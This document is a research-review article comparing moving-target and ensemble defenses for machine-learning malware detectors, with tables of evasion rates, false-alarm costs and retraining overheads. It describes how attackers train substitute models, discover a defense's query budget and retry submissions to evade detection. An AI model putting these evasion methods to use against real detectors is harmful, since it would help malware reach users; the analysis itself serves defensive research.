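The black-box attacker saw only the target's verdicts, while the gray-box attacker had the training data. Neither knew that the target was a moving-target defense, but Rashid and Such designed one transfer attack in case it was. The attacker trained four substitutes, one from each family in StratDef's pool. The black-box attacker trained them on the target's verdicts for about 1,400 to 1,500 files, and the gray-box attacker used the original training data. The attack altered a malicious sample until it evaded one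 substitute, undid any edits that the rules forbade, and checked that the result still worked. It then submitted to the target only the samples that evaded at least three of the four substitutes.

The evasion rate for this attack is the percentage of altered samples that evade the target, counting only samples that had already fooled the substitutes. For example, if an attacker started with 200 malicious files, produced one such sample from each of 50, and 48 of these evaded the target, the evasion rate would be 96%, although only 24% of the original files had got through. A stricter check on the substitutes can raise the rate by discarding unpromising samples, but it can't make more samples succeed. The rate is therefore useful to an attacker who wants to avoid failed attempts that might raise an alarm. A defender can't use it to work out what share of all malware could be altered to get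 through.

Some rates were based on small numbers. The gray-box result for majority voting on SLEIPNIR, for example, was based on fewer than ten successful samples.

### What the attacks achieved

Each "highest" evasion rate in the table is for the most easily evaded defense. For the transfer attack, that rate comes from the test in which the attacker trained the substitutes on the target's verdicts for all the available files. In tests that varied the number of files, the evasion rate on SLEIPNIR peaked at 53%. The query averages include the voting and single-model baselines.

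| Attack | DREBIN | SLEIPNIR | AndroZoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer, verdicts only, average of all strategies | 56% | 12.9% | 50.3% |
| Transfer, verdicts only, highest with all available files | 96.3% | 42.3% | 96.1% |
| Query, verdicts only, average | 72% | 69% | 90.3% |
| Query, verdicts only, highest | 99% | 91% | 100% |
| Query, training data known, average | 84.6% | 91% | 79.6% |
| Query, training data known, highest | 99% | 94% | 100% |

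The definition of the evasion rate can't apply to query attacks, which don't use substitutes. For those, the rate is presumably the share of malicious samples that evaded detection.

The transfer attack with four different substitute models evaded most defenses at least 65% of the time on the two Android datasets. Older attacks, which used one or more neural networks as substitutes, succeeded about 50% of the time. With the detector's verdicts on only about 100 files, the attacker evaded nearly all the moving-target defenses on AndroZoo more than 80% of the time.

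The transfer attack was much weaker on SLEIPNIR, where the attacker couldn't remove features. Its average evasion rate there was about 1% against Morphence and 0% against the veto vote, but the veto vote flagged many more benign files than most of the other defenses did.

Knowing the training data didn't always strengthen the transfer attack. Rashid and Such suggest that substitutes trained on the target's verdicts imitate its particular behavior, while those trained on the full dataset may overfit to that data. The gray-box attacker did better with queries, by copying features from benign software, starting with the most common. On DREBIN, fewer than 80 queries per file were enough to evade most defenses.

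The published gray-box averages don't entirely fit this account. On AndroZoo, the gray-box average is lower than the black-box average, although the text describes an overall improvement of about 20%. The gray-box average of 91% on SLEIPNIR is also hard to reconcile with a maximum of 94% and a veto vote that still resisted the attack. Swapping the two averages would remove most of the conflict.

The gray-box attacker also tried reusing one set of edits on several malicious files, which would have saved effort. This worked much less well, with average evasion rates of 20% on DREBIN, 4.7% on SLEIPNIR and 3.3% on AndroZoo. DeepMTD and MTDeep were the easiest to evade this way.

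### Moving targets that stood still

In practice, two of the four defenses, DeepMTD and MTDeep, hardly changed. DeepMTD renews its networks only when the system is idle, and when Rashid and Such submitted the same files 100 times each, its verdicts mostly stayed the same. MTDeep had computed a pure strategy, so a single network answered every query. Both defenses did poorly against every type of attack.

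The number of models made little difference. DeepMTD had 20 and was easier to evade than Morphence, which had four.

Morphence changed its pool, but on a schedule that an attacker could discover. Rashid and Such submitted one file 10,000 times and watched for a change in its verdict. The verdict differed between about 3,000 and 5,000 queries and again between 7,000 and 8,000, so they inferred that the query budget, the number of queries before the pool changes, was 1,000 or fewer. An attacker who knows the budget can collect labels or finish a query attack before the change. Most defenses fell in fewer than 150 queries on average, so a budget of 1,000 is more than enough for such an attack.

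The same experiment suggests that most of Morphence's renewals did not change the verdict on this file, assuming the pool changed every 1,000 queries. One file is very little evidence, but the black-box attack supports the same conclusion. The attacker collected more labels than one budget allows, so the substitutes learned from a mixture of old and new pools, and the samples built on them could still evade Morphence.

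Rashid and Such submitted each successful sample 100 times to see whether it would work again. The share of attempts that passed, which they call the repeat evasion rate, was 100% for DeepMTD, Morphence, MTDeep and both voting methods. This is little evidence about how well Morphence's renewals work, since 100 attempts fit easily within one query budget.

StratDef was the exception. Samples from the black-box transfer attack passed again 95% of the time on DREBIN, 53% on SLEIPNIR and 65.4% on AndroZoo. This is still little obstacle to an attacker who can retry. If each attempt is an independent draw, a file that passes 53% of the time has a 90% chance of getting through at least once in three attempts.

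### StratDef's mixed results

The transfer attack had the least success against StratDef. The black-box version evaded it less than 1% of the time on AndroZoo, and the gray-box version never evaded it on SLEIPNIR. StratDef did worse on DREBIN, where the gray-box attack evaded each of the four moving-target defenses at least 55% of the time.

The random draw may not be why StratDef resisted the black-box transfer attack. On AndroZoo, the voting ensembles and the single hardened network also resisted it well, though they don't change over time. Two of those baselines used the same models as StratDef. The simplest explanation is that the models were strong, partly because many of them had been hardened against samples built on the same four model families that the attacker used as substitutes. Separating the effect of the pool from that of the draw would require an attacker who used other types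 of model.

StratDef was weaker against query attacks. The black-box query attack evaded it only about 20% of the time on DREBIN, but it also succeeded on AndroZoo, where the transfer attack had failed. An attacker with the training data could often evade both StratDef and Morphence. Morphence resisted attackers with few queries slightly better than the other moving-target defenses did.

Some of the query attack's success against StratDef may have been luck. The attack edits a file, submits it and stops at the first benign verdict. Against a random detector, that verdict can come from the chance selection of a weak model instead of a better edit. The samples that succeeded on SLEIPNIR and AndroZoo passed again only about 54% of the time, which fits this explanation, though a lucky selection is still enough for an attacker who needs only one success.

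### How far the results apply

Because Rashid and Such edited lists of features instead of working programs, some of their altered samples might not run. For example, removing a function call while keeping its effect requires rewriting or disguising code. The evasion rates are therefore more likely to be too high on the Android datasets, where the attacker could remove features, than on SLEIPNIR.

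Half of the samples in each dataset were malicious, while most files that a real scanner checks are benign. DREBIN's apps date from 2010 to 2012, and the other two datasets are also several years old. The researchers split the files at random instead of by date, so the experiments don't show how well a changing detector works as malware changes.

Morphence, DeepMTD and MTDeep all come from image recognition. They still worked as malware detectors, with at least 90% accuracy on ordinary malware and benign files, but their designers might have adapted them differently. Rashid and Such also designed StratDef, the fourth defense in their comparison. But they published results in which StratDef fails, and the basic observations about DeepMTD and MTDeep don't depend on who made them.

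### Making the target move

Rashid and Such recommend that designers test whether their system actually changes once it is running. Pools should include different families of model, such as random forests and support vector machines as well as neural networks. Time or chance should trigger changes, not the number of queries, because users control the queries. Designers should assume that attackers will discover settings such as a query budget. Rashid and Such also suggest combining a moving target with a system that looks for suspicious series of queries, so that the defense can respond to an attack in progress.

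The advice about queries has the strongest support, because the experiments show that attackers can find the query budget. A timer would stop attackers from pacing the attack by counting queries, but they could still detect changes by resubmitting old files. Monitoring queries addresses the attack that worked best, but the study didn't test such monitoring.

The case for varying the detector more is weaker. If one model is much stronger than the others, forcing the detector to use all of them can make it easier to evade, as StratDef's results showed when each model was equally likely to be chosen. Changing the verdict from one attempt to the next also helps an attacker who can retry. Rashid and Such suggest cycling through models at prediction time to hide the schedule, but a detector that keeps its verdicts fixed between changes would not give the attacker a new chance at a different verdict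 on every attempt.

Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues also describe DeepTrust, their sequence of dissimilar networks, as unpredictable to an attacker. But it always gives the same file the same verdict, so any protection it offers doesn't come from changing over time.

### Newer designs

Ryan and colleagues object that the evaluation tested the original version of each defense and left out better successors, as well as MTDroid, a newer malware detector. They also find it unclear how often, if ever, DeepMTD renewed its networks during the tests. That would be a fair objection to DeepMTD's score, but a system that can renew itself only when idle may also renew too rarely on a busy server.

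Moving-target defenses can be divided into "naive" ones, which switch between fixed models, and "full" ones, which build new models while in use. MTDeep and StratDef are naive by this definition, so a patient attacker can study each of their models in turn. A literature search found 122 papers of interest but only four full designs: Morphence, DeepMTD, its successor Sardino, and MTDroid, which is the only one of the four that detects malware.

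Sardino removes DeepMTD's 45-minute delay. It trains networks that turn random numbers into the parameters of new sign classifiers and can produce a fresh set within milliseconds, between one camera frame and the next. Individual classifiers were 94.6% to 96.9% accurate, and a majority vote of 100 was half a percentage point more accurate than an earlier sign-recognition system. Sardino doesn't check the new classifiers before using them, because testing 100 of them took 7.2 seconds.

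Such rapid changes would make it pointless to study any particular set of classifiers. But an attacker who obtained the generator could produce any number of classifiers and look for input changes that fool most of them. Nasr and colleagues did much the same to Gmail's file-type model when they trained thousands of substitutes to defeat its secret reading positions.

*MTDroid* (2024) applies the idea to Android malware. It builds and rebuilds a pool of different types of models using different data, generates variants of each, and selects some of them for an ensemble. According to its abstract, the method significantly improved robustness to a wide range of attacks and outperformed the best existing methods on three datasets.

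MTDroid, described by Ryan and colleagues, starts with seven types of model, including decision trees, support vector machines and several neural networks, each trained on its own part of the data. It trains several variants of each on a mixture of ordinary and altered samples, ranks them by F1 score and selects at least one of every type. The selected models decide by majority vote. After a series of queries or too many failures, MTDroid retrains all the models in the background, reshuffling the data and adding newly received samples. In experiments, using more variants made MTDroid more robust but less accurate on unaltered apps.

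MTDroid's pool is closer to what Rashid and Such recommend than Morphence's or DeepMTD's, because its models differ in both type and training data. But its renewal partly depends on queries, which they advise against. Ryan and colleagues also doubt that parts of the design would work outside the laboratory. A detector can't count the malicious apps it has missed, because it has classified them as benign. The new samples also need correct labels. If MTDroid used its own verdicts as labels, malware that had evaded it would enter the training data as benign, and the next pool would learn to let it through.

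### Household devices and changing malware

Ryan and colleagues value new models mainly as a way to protect the Internet of Things, meaning connected devices such as cameras and household appliances. An attacker can buy such a device and study its detector for as long as they like. If each device builds its own models, what the attacker learns from one may not apply to the others.

These devices often have little computing power or memory, which makes frequent retraining difficult. Ryan and colleagues suggest doing the adversarial training once, on a base model, and letting new models inherit its robustness. This would save work, but all the models would then share a base, which caused problems for Morphence. They also warn that an attacker could flood a device with queries so that it has no time to build new models. Replacing the models one at a time would reduce this risk.

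Ryan and colleagues found only one moving-target design for devices with little computing power, EI-MTD, which classifies images. It puts a different small model on each device, and a central controller uses a Stackelberg game to choose which device will classify each image. Training the small models to differ raised their accuracy on altered images by about 33%. But Ryan and colleagues question why the controller should send images to weak devices when a central server could run all the models. Their paper is a review and doesn't test a new detector, so it doesn't show that a full moving target would withstand the attacks that defeated the earlier designs.

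Malware detectors already have to change because malware and benign software both evolve, and old training data goes out of date. Rashid and Such suggest monitoring for this drift and retiring the models that it has made vulnerable. It is unclear whether routine retraining also makes evasion harder. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) raises this question for Android malware, comparing a detector that never retrains with one whose training set grows over time. A detector that keeps all its old data and features may learn to recognize this year's malware but still miss malware disguised with the same benign-looking additions that fooled last year's model.

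## What it costs to run several models

An extra model takes computing time, but somebody also has to investigate its false alarms and retrain it as malware changes.

### False alarms

Rashid and Such also measured how often the defenses in their comparison flagged benign files. They sent each defense more than 1,000 files, mixing altered malware, unaltered malware and benign files, and varied the share of altered malware from 10% to 90%. Morphence, like the veto vote, had a high false positive rate, while StratDef better balanced catching malware with avoiding false positives. The study shows these rates only as graphs, but in their paper on StratDef, Rashid and Such report that the veto vote's false positive rate was as high as 25% on DREBIN, which is why they left it out of that paper's main comparison.

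Suppose an organization scans 10,000 benign files a day and an analyst needs ten minutes to clear each false alarm.

| Detector | False positive rate | False alarms a day | Analyst hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single strict detector | 0.1% | 10 | 1.7 |
| Single detector | 1% | 100 | 17 |
| Veto vote of three 1% detectors, independent errors | 3% | 297 | 50 |
| Veto vote at its worst on DREBIN | 25% | 2,500 | 417 |

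Suppose ten malicious files also arrive each day. If the single 1% detector catches nine of them, only nine of its 109 alarms are real. If the veto vote of three catches all ten, it stops one more malicious file but raises 197 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much an infection would cost the organization.

No operator would accept the false-positive rate in the last row. A vendor would raise the members' thresholds until the rate was tolerable, and the vote would then miss more malware.

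In *Waste not*, Marques, Rhode and Gashi (2021) studied this trade-off with 37 neural networks left over from a search for the best training settings. Developers normally keep the best network from such a search and discard the rest. Each network's input is ten measurements, such as processor use, memory use and packets sent, taken every second while a program runs in a virtual machine. The researchers tested every set of up to ten networks on 1,925 malicious and 2,141 benign programs. They did not alter the programs to evade detection.

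| Rule | Malware caught | Benign programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One network, average | 54.8% | 17.5% |
| One network, the most accurate | 89.9% | 27.4% |
| Veto vote of ten, average | 83.4% | about 35% |
| Unanimous vote of ten, average | about 22% | 3.8% |

Marques and colleagues give figures for what each rule gains but show what it loses only in graphs. The two approximate figures in the table follow from their published averages. For a pair of networks, the share of benign programs that at least one flags is the sum of their separate rates minus the share that both flag:

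17.55% + 17.55% − 11.96% = 23.14%

Extending this calculation to sets of ten gives the figures above.

The networks missed partly different programs, but their misses overlapped far more than those of independent detectors would. Ten independent networks that each missed 45% of malware would all miss the same program about 0.04% of the time. These networks did so 16.6% of the time, and all 37 networks missed 101 of the malicious programs.

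The most accurate single network caught more malware than the average veto vote of ten and flagged fewer benign programs. The best set of eight caught even more malware, 94.8%, which is every malicious program that any of the 37 networks could catch. Both results benefit from hindsight, because the network and the set were chosen for doing best on these same programs. Majority votes mostly did better than the worst networks but worse than the best.

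How long each network monitored a program, from one second to about 19, was one of the two settings that made the networks differ most. Sets with a wide range of monitoring times caught more malware under a veto vote, but they also cause a delay, because the vote can't clear a program until the slowest network has finished.

### Computing time and memory

A fixed vote runs every member on every file. A random draw runs only one model, but the detector has to keep every model it might draw ready. When Rashid and Such timed both, the vote took much longer because it had to wait for all its members, while StratDef took about as long as a single model. The vote also used the most memory. One of its models for Windows malware alone needed more than 0.7 GB.

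StratDef saves memory by loading only the models it has some chance of choosing. Of the nine models in the Best pool for DREBIN, it loads two with the game-based odds it uses against the strongest attacker, five with odds based on rank, and all nine with equal odds. The game-based version therefore uses the least memory but also chooses among the fewest models.

Running a vote's members in parallel reduces the wait to that of the slowest member, but the total amount of computing stays the same.

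Regularly replacing the models in a pool adds training work. In the malware tests, Morphence was set to replace its four networks after every 1,000 queries. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, report that VirusTotal processes over a million files a day. At that volume, Morphence would need a new pool about every 86 seconds, or 4,000 newly trained networks a day. Changing the pool less often would reduce training but give attackers more time with each pool. Rashid and Such acknowledge that the efficiency of moving-target defenses needs more study.

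### Ten antivirus engines on a campus network

*CloudAV* (Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian, 2008) reports measurements from daily use of an older design that combined commercial antivirus products. The service ran for more than six months in university computer labs. A small program on each computer intercepted new software before it could run and sent it to central servers, where ten antivirus engines and two systems that observe a program's behavior examined it in parallel.

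The researchers also tested the antivirus engines on 7,220 malware samples collected over a year. The table shows the average share that at least one engine detected.

| Number of engines | Malware up to three months old | Malware up to a week old |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.9% | 59.6% |
| 2 | 87.7% | 77.6% |
| 3 | 92.0% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 94.8% | 90.5% |
| 10 | 96.7% | 94.4% |

Across the full year of malware, coverage rose from 83% with one engine to 98% with ten. Most of the gain came from the first few engines, and the choice of engines mattered as much as their number. On malware up to a week old, the best three engines detected 93.6%, almost as much as all ten, while the worst three detected 69.1%. The best single engine detected 78.6%, slightly more than the average pair of engines.

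These engines came from different companies with their own collections of malware, so they were more likely to differ than models trained on one dataset. The samples were malware already in circulation, not files altered to evade all ten engines. The figures also cover only malware, so they don't measure false alarms. An administrator could require several engines to agree before blocking a program, which would reduce both coverage and false alarms.

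Examining a new program took about 1.3 seconds on average, but the service rarely had to do it. In a month of data from 50 lab computers, users started programs about 20,500 times a day, but only 217 different programs a day. The service answered more than 99.8% of requests by reusing stored verdicts for identical files, so examining new programs took less than five minutes a day. Examining a million new files a day at the same speed would require at least 16 copies of the whole system running continuously.

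Storing verdicts makes it practical to run ten engines, but a classifier that picks a model at random for every decision can't reuse old verdicts. In this lab, it would have made 20,500 decisions a day instead of 217. It would also repeat its mistakes more often. If one model in 100 flags a popular benign program that users start 1,000 times a day, and each model is equally likely to be picked, that program alone would cause about ten false alarms a day.

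Every additional engine also gives attackers more code to attack. Oberheide and colleagues note that researchers had found severe security flaws in nearly every vendor's engines. They ran each engine in its own virtual machine so that the operator could discard a compromised one and restart from a clean copy. They also let the service return a verdict without waiting for slow or failed engines. The verdict on a file can then depend on which engines finished in time, even if the voting rule stays the same.

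Storing the files also let the service rescan them after each McAfee update and identify the computers that had already run newly detected malware. The samples that McAfee's updates eventually covered had gone undetected for an average of 48 days.

### Thresholds and combinations

Adding a model to a veto vote means the others need stricter thresholds. Suppose an operator can accept a false positive rate of 1% from a veto vote of ten models. If their errors are independent, each model has to stay at about 0.1%, where it catches less malware than at 1%. Measuring such a low rate takes many benign files, because a test set of 10,000 would give only about ten false alarms per model. If the models tend to flag the same benign files, their thresholds can be looser, but the developer has to measure this overlap and check it again after retraining.

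Testing combinations can take even longer. There are about 348 million ways to choose ten networks from 37, and Marques and colleagues needed about ten days on three 20-core machines to evaluate them all. They estimated that sets of eleven would take more than a month. These times cover only combining saved predictions, not training or running the networks. A developer looking for one good set can skip most of the combinations, but retraining one network makes the results outdated for every set that contains it.

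### Malware that gets through again after an update

A detector's training data can grow to billions of files, which makes retraining on all of it impractical. With continual learning, the developer instead updates the model mainly on new samples. The best-known risk is forgetting, a drop in accuracy on older data.

Ghiani and colleagues studied a less visible problem, which they call security regression. A malicious file that the model detected before an update gets past it afterward. This can happen even if the overall detection rate improves, because

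change in detection rate = share newly caught − share newly missed

If an update tested on 1,000 malicious files catches 60 that the old model missed but misses 40 that the old model caught, the detection rate rises by two percentage points. Anyone who still has one of those 40 files can use it again.

The researchers tested five methods of updating on four Android detectors and three datasets. After an update, the detectors missed up to 3–6% of the malware they had previously detected. To reduce these losses, the researchers added a penalty to the training objective for each sample:

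penalty = λ × (α + βc) × ½ × (new output − old output)²

Here c is 1 if the old model labeled the sample correctly and 0 if it didn't, and the other Greek letters are weights the developer chooses. The penalty grows as the new model departs from the old one, especially where the old one was right. It reduced the losses by up to half and kept detection competitive in most cases.

These experiments covered ordinary updates, but a moving-target defense may replace its models much more often, and each replacement could let through malware that earlier models caught. If each new pool of models independently missed a random 3% of known malware, about 60% of that malware would get through at least once in 30 changes. The real figure would probably be lower, because different pools would tend to miss the same files. A list of known malicious files would stop exact copies but not slightly modified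 ones.

The penalty may also work against the purpose of a moving target, which depends on new models catching what the old ones missed. Setting α to zero limits the penalty to samples the old model got right, so the new model can differ from it on the others. But two models with nearly the same outputs for all the malware they have learned to detect may also miss the same altered malware.

### Alerts that analysts can't reproduce

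An analyst who reruns a file through a randomized classifier while investigating an alert may get a different verdict. When Rashid and Such submitted the same files to StratDef repeatedly, its verdicts varied by an average of 5.7% on DREBIN and 2.7% on SLEIPNIR.

An average like this probably comes from a few files that often get a different verdict, rather than from most files occasionally getting one, since competent models agree about most files. For example, if StratDef's verdict were a coin toss for 11.4% of the files and never changed for the rest, the less common verdict for each file would make up 5.7% of all its answers.

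Files that the detector rarely flags are difficult for an analyst. If it flags a file 5.7% of the time, the analyst has to resubmit the file about 12 times for an even chance of another alert. Someone who tries only once or twice will probably dismiss the first alert as a mistake, even though the model that flagged the file may be the only one in the pool that recognizes the malware.

The operator can avoid this problem by recording which model answered and letting analysts run that model directly. If the pool changes, the operator also has to keep the retired models. In the Morphence example, the operator would archive 4,000 networks a day, and an attacker who stole the archive could study how the pools are built.

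Using several models can also make a verdict harder to explain, even when the analyst can reproduce it. With a linear detector like Drebin, the analyst can look up which features added most to the score. A vote of ten such detectors gives ten lists, which may not agree. If the system picks a model at random, a verdict may change simply because a different model checked the file.

### One stronger model for the same budget

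A defender with enough computing power to run several models could instead use it to improve a single model. Dbouk and Shanbhag compared these options on the CIFAR-10 photographs. A conventional ensemble, which runs all its networks on each image, was more robust than a single adversarially trained network of the same design but needed four times as much computing. A larger single network, also adversarially trained, matched the ensemble's robustness with the same amount of computing. They concluded that this kind of ensemble is obsolete for designers who want both robustness and efficiency.

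Their randomized ensemble was about as robust as these two options and used only a fraction of the computing to classify images, but the defender still has to train and store every network.

The comparison may have a different result for malware, where a larger network isn't the only alternative to an ensemble. For example, a tool that unpacks documents would have helped PDFrate detect malicious PDFs hidden inside other PDFs more than extra trees would have.

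Experiments on malware haven't settled whether several models work better than a single hardened one. Single hardened models came close to StratDef in the StratDef paper's own tests, and a single hardened model beat Li and Li's ensemble on one of two datasets. A fair test would give both designs the same amount of computation and set their thresholds to produce the same number of false alarms.
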